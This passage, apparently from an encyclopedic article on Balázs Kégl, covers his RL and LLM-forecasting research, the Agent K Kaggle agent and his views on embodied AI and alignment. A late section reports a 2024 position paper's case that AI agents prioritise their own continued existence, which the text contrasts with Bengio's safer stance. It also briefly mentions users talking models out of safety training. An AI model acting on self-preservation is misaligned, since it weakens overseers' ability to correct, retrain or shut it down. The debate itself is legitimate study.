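The margins of error on the rewards are about one percentage point or less. With raw angles, the two mixtures beat every other model by more than 20 points. The third row gives the clearest evidence of why. It uses the same kind of model as the second, but the planner sees only the average prediction, and the score drops by 25 points. PETS, a well-known method from 2018, trains several single-curve networks on different random samples of the data. Their combined prediction could in principle have two peaks, but every sample contains cases from both sides of the jump, so each network learns much the same blurred average.

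Without the jump, uncertainty hardly mattered for planning. Models that gave the planner only their average prediction did slightly better than their probabilistic versions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Uncertainty did seem to matter in training. An ordinary network trained to minimise squared error reached 96.3 per cent, while a network trained to predict a bell curve of varying width reached 98.7 per cent, even though the planner used only the mean of each. Kégl and colleagues hypothesised that learning the width somehow keeps errors from building up over the ten simulated steps. The autoregressive structure made no clear difference to the final reward, but they still preferred it because engineers may distrust a simulator whose predictions break physical constraints.

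They also wanted a way to choose a model without running the whole loop. Data from random actions were too easy to predict to be a good test. On raw angles, even linear regression explained 83 per cent of the variance ten steps ahead, against 87 to 93 per cent for the other models. On data from a partly trained controller, linear regression explained 4 per cent and the autoregressive mixture 81 per cent. Of the scores they tried, this ten-step accuracy best predicted performance in control, but only roughly, since the ordinary mixture explained only 57 per cent and controlled the arm as well as the autoregressive one.

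The best PETS result reached 70 per cent in 840 steps, little more than four runs of the arm. The published PETS implementation that Kégl and his co-authors compared against had needed two to four times as many. Most of that gain came from a schedule of short runs and frequent retraining, which is only practical if the model can be retrained repeatedly without anyone watching over it, since one failed training run can ruin everything after it. This brought Kégl back to the problem of automatic tuning, and he and his co-authors released the benchmark as a RAMP kit.

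Kégl and his co-authors acknowledged that it is uncertain how far the results extend beyond Acrobot. The simulated arm has no noise, and its jump comes from how the angles are written down, which someone who understands the system can fix with sines and cosines. The mixture is most valuable where nobody knows of such a fix, or where a small difference really does lead to a different future. They did not test how common such cases are in industrial systems.

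### Language models as forecasters

By 2024 Kégl's group was asking whether a model needed to be trained on the system at all. Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and researchers had found that they can also continue a series of numbers. In *Zero-shot Model-based Reinforcement Learning using Large Language Models*, Benechehab, El Hili and colleagues (2024) used this ability to predict the movements of simulated robots. Abdelhakim Benechehab, of Huawei and the French engineering school EURECOM, was the first author. Thomas was again a co-author, and Kégl was the last author.

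An LLM reads one sequence at a time, but a robot has many joints that move together, and forecasting each joint separately ignores the connections between them. The group's method, Disentangled In-Context Learning (DICL), therefore first turns the measurements into uncorrelated variables using principal component analysis, the linear method that Kégl had generalised to curves in his thesis. It then rescales each variable and writes it as a row of three-digit numbers, such as "150, 516, 850". The LLM continues each row, and the method converts the results back into joint positions and speeds. The LLM's weights never change. The group used Meta's Llama 3 models, which treat every number from 0 to 999 as a single symbol, so one pass gives a probability for every possible next value.

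The method also saves computation, because half of the new variables are enough. Its effect on accuracy is less clear. Over seven sets of robot data, the best version had a mean squared error of 3.59, compared with 3.92 for the same LLM forecasting each measurement separately and 4.06 for a small neural network trained on the same short record. The margins of error are 0.3 to 0.6, so these differences could be due to chance. Larger LLMs weren't reliably more accurate either. Without the transformation, a model with one billion parameters did about as well as one with 70 billion.

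The evidence for DICL's uncertainty estimates is somewhat better. A version that also includes the robot's actions had larger errors, between 4.1 and 4.5, but its probabilities matched the actual outcomes more closely. Its mismatch, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.46, against 0.55 for the small network. Benechehab and colleagues then presented two uses of DICL as proofs of concept. They used it to estimate how well a given policy would perform, and to generate extra training data for a reinforcement learning algorithm, which they reported then learned from fewer real steps.

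*AdaPTS* (2025) addresses the same difficulty with models built for forecasting instead of LLMs. Such models are trained on many time series but typically handle one variable at a time. AdaPTS adapts them to make probabilistic forecasts of several variables together. It was tested on four public data sets, at two forecast horizons each. AdaPTS was more accurate than the unmodified forecasting model Moment on five of the eight tasks, equal on two and worse on one.

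### Agent K

The most publicised project was an attempt to automate the work of a data scientist. *Large Language Models Orchestrating Structured Reasoning Achieve Kaggle Grandmaster Level* (Grosnit, Maraval et al., November 2024) presented Agent K, a program that takes the web address of a Kaggle contest and submits predictions. Antoine Grosnit and Alexandre Maraval shared first authorship. Kégl was one of three corresponding authors, with Haitham Bou-Ammar of Huawei and University College London and Jun Wang of University College London. Co-authors Benechehab, Thomas, Youssef Attia El Hili and Giuseppe Paolo had also worked on DICL.

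Agent K used an open LLM, Qwen-2.5 72B, without further training. It first set up the contest by having the LLM write code to load the data, compute the score and format the predictions. General tests checked each piece. If a piece failed, the LLM read the error message and tried again. If the pieces failed only in combination, it wrote down a likely cause and went back through the earlier stages in order, deciding at each whether to rewrite the code. Code that passed went into a database for use in later contests. The setup succeeded at the first attempt 71 per cent of the time, and within ten attempts for 92.5 per cent of contests.

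The next stage was building a model. For images and text, the LLM assembled a neural network from pretrained parts, a hyperparameter search tuned it, and another tool could blend several networks. For tables, which made up 55 per cent of the tasks, the LLM mostly prepared the data, and much of the modelling skill came from a human-written automatic modelling library that Huawei had built on RAMP.

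Kaggle gives the title of Grandmaster to competitors with at least five gold medals. Agent K entered 65 contests, and its scores would have earned six gold, three silver and seven bronze medals under Kaggle's thresholds. But Grosnit and colleagues applied the thresholds to every contest, including practice and community contests for which Kaggle awards no medals. One of the six golds was in "sbu-ai-finalproject", a contest with 37 teams, where gold meant finishing in the top three. Another was in a contest with 41 teams.

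They also calculated a chess-style rating from the results of 5,856 people who had entered at least three of the same contests. Agent K's rating of 1542 put it in the top 38 per cent. That was within the middle half of the Grandmasters in the group, but most people would take "Grandmaster level" to mean a higher rank than that.

In September 2025 Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues revised the paper and retitled it *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance*. Agent K had improved, but they now made a more modest claim, comparing it to the median Kaggle Master, one rank below Grandmaster. Over 81 contests it reached the level of nine gold, eight silver and twelve bronze medals, and its rating rose to 1694, in the top 18 per cent of 7,311 people. They also separated contests that award medals from those that don't. Only four of the nine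 golds were in contests that award medals, and a Grandmaster needs five.

Another problem remains after the revision. The contests were over and winners often publish their methods, so an LLM's training data may include them. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues at Kaggle (2025) raised this concern about LLM evaluation in general, reporting in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that every major LLM they had tested had learned the contents of Kaggle's standard test data sets in detail. *AgentGA* (2026), on a similar agent, therefore treats scores on past contests as performance with whatever public knowledge the LLM has, not as solving each task from scratch.

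Some evidence suggests that the effect is small. For *MLE-bench* (2024), a set of 75 past Kaggle contests, researchers rewrote all the descriptions to hide where they came from, and an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about the same as with the originals. However, they changed only the descriptions, so an LLM might still recognise a data set from its column names.

Grosnit and colleagues gave a simpler agent the same LLM as Agent K, Qwen, and tested it with and without the ability to look up relevant Kaggle notebooks and discussions. Over about 70 contests, Agent K reached the level of eight golds, compared with five for the simpler agent with the lookup and three without it. All three had the same possible exposure to old solutions through Qwen, so Agent K's lead must come mostly from its design. Its structured stages alone account for nearly all of that lead, with seven golds, eight silvers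 and eleven bronzes, compared with eight, seven and eleven for the full system. These results don't make the comparison with people any fairer, because people entered the contests before the winning solutions were public.

Testing an agent in a contest that is still running avoids most of the difficulty. *CoMind* (2025), another LLM agent, competed in eight such contests and came fourth out of 1,966 in one of them. In March 2026, according to NVIDIA, a data scientist guiding a group of LLM agents won a Kaggle practice contest on predicting which customers would leave a telephone company. The winning entry combined 150 models, chosen from 850 the agents had helped build.

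## Public views on AI, 2015 to 2026: language models, embodiment and alignment

In February 2015, while running the Center for Data Science, Kégl said in the interview *Balázs Kégl* that he doubted anyone would automate city driving within ten years but expected self-driving on highways soon. He concluded, without giving a date, that most of the world's 50 million or so truck drivers would lose their jobs.

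The ten years ended in February 2025. By then Waymo, a sister company of Google, was selling driverless rides in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Gwern's *'AI safety' tag*, an online bibliography, lists a study of these cars' crashes over 7.1 million miles. Kégl's forecast was wrong if he meant that no company would manage driverless city driving, but right if he meant city driving in general, since people still did almost all of it. He also seems to have had the order wrong, at least for taxis, since Waymo carried passengers on city streets for years before it opened freeway rides to the public in late 2025.

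Most truck drivers still had their jobs in 2026. The forecast about them also followed only weakly from the one about highways. If trucks can drive themselves on highways but not in cities, somebody still has to drive them to and from the highway, and drivers who work locally are hardly affected.

Kégl worried more broadly about the speed of change. He said that institutions were even less prepared for AI than individuals, that political and economic elites were "living in the past", and that schools were preparing children for the world of twenty or fifty years ago. He also said people would have to learn to work less. He gave no dates or measures for these claims, so they can't be checked against the record. He listed common sense and systems that adapt to their environment among the hard technical problems, and returned to both once LLMs were in wide use.

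### The newsletter and the podcast

Kégl started a newsletter, *I, Scientist*, in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. The first essay, subtitled "How to make AGI rational", comments on a video by John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system that can understand, learn and apply knowledge across as wide a range of tasks as a person can.

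In May 2023 Kégl published *The case for aligning the AI scientist*. Aligning an AI means getting it to act according to human intentions and values. The title seems to apply this idea to the human researcher, since the subtitle advises putting on your own oxygen mask before helping others. Kégl discussed the same theme as a guest on Karen Wong's podcast, in *Is AI Alignment Possible before we have Aligned Ourselves?* Later that May he had GPT-4 talk to itself, and described the results as ranging "from batshit crazy to informative but not yet human".

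*On hallucinations*, from December 2023, is about the false statements that LLMs produce. Its subtitle calls hallucinations "the unseen backbone of intelligence and LLMs". That week, Willison (2023) quoted a similar remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, that hallucination is all LLMs do and people complain only when the result is false. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* explains more plainly that a model guesses for the same reason as a student in a multiple-choice test, because a guess sometimes earns a point. If so, changing how developers score answers may be part of the remedy.

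Kégl released 28 episodes of his podcast, *I, scientist with Balazs Kegl*, between 2023 and October 2025. His guests included biologists, philosophers and physicists, among them Vava Gligorov, who had worked with him on the LHCb trigger. According to the notes to *Vava Gligorov* (2023), when Gligorov asked why he had started the podcast, their discussion included spirituality and science, and a "daily dilemma" at the Center for Data Science between truth and importance.

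### Knowing and relevance

That dilemma is among the main ideas Kégl took from Vervaeke, who distinguishes four kinds of knowing. Cycling to work can illustrate them.

- Propositional knowing is knowledge that one can state, such as the fact that a bicycle has two wheels. The Lyceum Institute's *What does it mean to know?* (2023) points out that this is what people ordinarily mean by knowledge.
- Procedural knowing is skill, such as being able to ride.
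- Perspectival knowing is a grasp of one's situation from the inside. A cyclist in traffic notices an opening car door and ignores the shop signs.
- Participatory knowing comes from the way a person and their surroundings have shaped each other, so that a street presents itself as somewhere to ride. In *Live Q and A with John Vervaeke* (2020), Vervaeke called it the deepest of the four.

An LLM learns from text, which mostly records propositional knowledge. In June 2023, Kégl began *From propositions to who I am*, a series of essays on the four kinds of knowing, and in September he published the part on propositional knowing.

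Vervaeke's other idea is relevance realization, the ability to pick out what matters from far more information than anyone could consider. In the notes to his conversation with Csaba Szepesvári, a reinforcement learning researcher at Google DeepMind and the University of Alberta, Kégl called the choice of what to predict and what to ignore "the most important question of AGI". The question arises directly in model-based reinforcement learning. In the Acrobot experiments, the researchers had answered it in advance, because the simulator supplied only a few measurements, all of them useful. A robot in a street has to work out for itself what is relevant. Kégl also applied the idea to science in *Jonas Gonzalez* (2023), an episode with a Huawei colleague. They discussed how people decide which proposition is worth proving, and Kégl asked why he had worked on the Higgs boson.

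Some of Kégl's guests go further. Johannes Jaeger, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, wrote a paper on relevance realization with Vervaeke, Anna Riedl and others, and Kégl published notes on it in January 2024. Jaeger holds that cognition isn't computation. He argues that computers work in "small worlds", where someone has already defined the problem, while organisms have to define their own problems to stay alive. The notes also include the claim that AGI doom happens only in a small world, which is probably Jaeger's view.

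The same notes contain the obvious objection that computation might still approximate cognition well, and the reply that it might, though cognition wouldn't work that way. But if the approximation can be good enough, the argument sets no limit on what a computer can do and only concerns how to describe what the computer is doing. Kégl was clearly sympathetic to Jaeger, but his own published case against relying on LLMs doesn't need the claim that cognition is beyond computation.

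### *A Call for Embodied AI*

He made that case with two Huawei colleagues, Giuseppe Paolo in Paris and Jonas Gonzalez-Billandon in London. Their 2024 position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, *A Call for Embodied AI*, argued that larger LLMs trained on more data won't amount to AGI.

Paolo and colleagues' main objection, taken from Vervaeke and Shawn Coyne, is that LLMs cannot properly "care" about the truth. An animal that is wrong about where to find water goes thirsty. Nothing comparable happens to an LLM that writes a false sentence, so on this view it has no reason of its own to check the sentence or look for better information. They thought that this is why LLMs make things up and are hard to align, and that fine-tuning and human feedback ease these symptoms without removing the cause. They also objected that an LLM stays fixed after training and learns which things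 occur together in text but not what causes what.

This seems slightly at odds with the subtitle of *On hallucinations*, published two months earlier. The two are compatible if thinking requires making things up and the missing part is a motive to check them.

Paolo and colleagues proposed embodied AI instead, and they used the term broadly. A system counts as embodied if it senses its environment, acts on it and learns from what happens. It needn't be a robot. One of their examples, a natural one at Huawei, is a router that learns from the traffic in a telecommunications network and adapts to it. They listed four components:

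- **Perception** turns raw signals into a form the agent can use.
- **Action** covers both quick reflexes and planning with a learned model, for which they cited Kégl's Acrobot study.
- **Memory** ranges from what the agent needs for its current task to records of particular past events.
- **Learning** has to continue throughout the agent's life. This is difficult because neural networks tend to lose old skills as they acquire new ones.

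The components fit active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that an agent constantly predicts what it will sense. When a prediction fails, the agent can correct its model or act to bring the world closer to the prediction. The proposal still includes LLMs, as something like a baby's inborn expectations.

The most original part of the paper concerns learning theory. Standard theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source that the learner doesn't affect, and Kégl's own theorem on principal curves made the same assumption. But an agent's actions change the data it learns from. For example, a program that predicts which advertisements people will click also determines which ones they see, and so which clicks it learns from next. LLMs are increasingly affecting their data too, as their output fills the web pages that developers will use to train later models. Reinforcement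 learning does let the agent collect its own data, but its theory mostly concerns whether the agent approaches the best possible behaviour in a fixed environment. In practice, agents often don't, and two runs that differ only in their random numbers can produce quite different agents. Paolo and colleagues set out what a new theory should cover, including ways to judge the quality of the data an agent collects, but they didn't develop the theory itself.

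Their evidence that intelligence requires embodiment is weaker. They cited a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, in which one kitten moved itself around a carousel while another was carried along and saw the same things. Only the active kitten developed normal vision. This is good evidence that kittens need to move to learn to see, but much weaker evidence about a program that learns from billions of documents, since the passive kitten had no other way to learn. They also pointed out that every known form of intelligence is embodied, but until recently every known form had evolved in animals, so this doesn't show which features of animals are necessary for intelligence.

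Other researchers disagreed about whether language models need sensory grounding to understand meaning. In a debate that Alkis Piskas summarised on an online philosophy forum, Yann LeCun, Brenden Lake and Jacob Browning argued that they do, while Ellie Pavlick, David Chalmers and Gary Lupyan argued that they don't. One of the main issues was whether some abstract content, most obviously mathematics, is independent of the senses.

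### Social media, rules and goals

Paolo and colleagues thought the recommendation systems of social media were closer to embodiment than LLMs were. These systems have a clear goal, to keep people engaged, and they learn almost entirely from their own interactions with users. They adapt to each person, and sometimes show a post mainly to find out whether the person likes it. On the podcast in March 2025, the three went further and agreed, according to Kégl's notes, that social media AI "is already an embodied AI that is seamlessly rewiring us". Kégl also said he wanted access to "the Algorithm" at an intermediate level, presumably between clicking on posts and rewriting the code.

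The notes to the same episode refer to Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, a book of stories about robots that must obey three laws, and to "the impossibility of propositional alignment", the idea that no set of stated rules will make an AI behave well. In the paper, they had argued that people align children and pets without writing down everything they want, and that developers could do something similar with an embodied AI by adjusting its goals. They considered this easier than editing a vast collection of training data, but did not think it would solve the problem completely and still wanted oversight.

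Their own example weakens their argument. Engagement is about as clear a goal as a developer could choose, yet they acknowledged that systems pursuing it can encourage addiction and spread harmful content. The difficulty was finding a goal whose pursuit has good results, and embodiment doesn't remove it.

They also overstated how propositional current methods are. In training with human feedback, people usually compare two answers and pick the better one, often without being able to state a rule. The results can be shallow, and users still find ways to talk models out of their safety training, but alignment may not require an AI to care as people do. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares AIs to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they make some mistakes that no person would make. An AI with a "complex tangle of strange alien drives" might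 also be reliable enough.

The sharpest disagreement is about self-preservation. Paolo and colleagues wanted agents to prioritize their own continued existence and their bonds with people, because an agent with something to lose would learn the value of truth. Yoshua Bengio, Kégl's co-author on hyperparameter search, wants to avoid building such agents. In *AI Scientists*, he proposed systems that produce theories but never act on their own, so that people could benefit from them without solving alignment first. *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, a TIME article on a later version of the proposal, treats signs of self-preservation in an AI as something to guard against. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* traces the danger to unintended goals that models pick up, partly by imitating people.

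Which side is right depends on whether an AI that wants to survive would come to value people or compete with them. The safeguard in the 2024 paper is the bond with people, but Paolo and colleagues didn't explain how to build it. According to the podcast notes, "the only answer" to the trouble with optimisation "is love", which gives engineers little to test. Without such a safeguard, Bengio's position looks safer.

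### Existential risk

Kégl objects to the way people argue about existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In his notes to a January 2024 podcast episode, he wrote that he disagreed with the "doom vs zoom" framing. A main subject of his conversation with Wong was the danger in people's fears about AI.

His October 2023 essay *What's wrong with Max Tegmark's river metaphor* makes a similar complaint about one of the best-known people warning of the risk. Its subtitle calls the metaphor "a metaphysical disposition that puts the wrong framing around the debate". Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Max Tegmark* introduces him as outspoken about both the long-term risks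 of AI and its possibilities.

In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, Tegmark argued that we should fear machines' competence, because a machine that is very good at reaching its goals can do enormous harm if those goals conflict with ours, whether or not it is conscious. This argument holds even if machines can't care or understand, and may even be stronger in that case. Kégl and Gonzalez-Billandon discussed much the same danger in July 2023, describing a "high-functioning zombie", an agent smart enough to plan but not smart enough to see the harm its plans may cause.

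### The results of 2026

In the notes to the March 2025 episode, Kégl wrote that he and his co-authors agreed that the singularity, "if even a thing, is very far" and that LLMs "will not lead there". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves too fast for people to follow.

At the time, the best public models could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. By early 2026, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that the best models could achieve the same success rate on tasks that take several hours or more. In mathematics, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had already solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By 2026, AI systems were also using Lean to prove theorems that had been open questions.

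These results count against the claim that an LLM can't adjust its knowledge or look for valuable information. To complete hours' worth of programming, an agent has to run its code, find out what went wrong and change its plan. Agent K, which Kégl helped build in 2024, already did this on a smaller scale.

Kégl could reply that such agents are partly embodied, since the 2024 paper allows for digital environments and mentions AutoGPT, an early LLM agent, as a promising sign. But if running code and reading the output counts as acting and sensing, then the companies building LLMs were already moving toward embodied AI, and the contrast between LLMs and embodied AI is much smaller than the paper suggests. The remaining difference would be the requirement that learning last, since an agent can correct itself during a task and still have the same network at the end.

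The proofs are a weaker test of whether an AI needs to care about truth, because Lean rejects invalid steps whatever the AI's motives. They do show that an outside check can substitute for caring about truth where such a check exists, but most questions in medicine or politics have none.

AlphaProof's success is only partial evidence that a machine can judge relevance. Anyone looking for a proof has to choose among endless possible steps, and a system that finds a proof has evidently chosen well. But people had picked the Olympiad problems beforehand. Kégl's question about why he worked on the Higgs boson is about choosing a problem, which AlphaProof didn't have to do.

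The results also provide little evidence about robots, social media or whether an AI can have values of its own. Epoch AI's *disagreements on agi timelines* describes agency and common sense as skills that remained hard for AI even as its reasoning improved, which partly supports Kégl. METR's figures suggest that the gap has since narrowed in software. They also make "very far" seem a less reliable forecast, although he and his co-authors gave no date to check.

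Kégl doesn't appear to have revised any of these views in public. If anything, the ideas he was exploring had become more radical. In 2024 he and his co-authors treated hardware as one of six challenges, mainly a matter of cost, energy, heat and size. According to the notes to the podcast episode of 8 October 2025, with the retired electronics engineer Glen Reuschling, AGI will require rethinking "the whole computer science stack", though it is unclear which of the two said so. That was still the latest episode in spring 2026, so the podcast had not yet covered the year's results.
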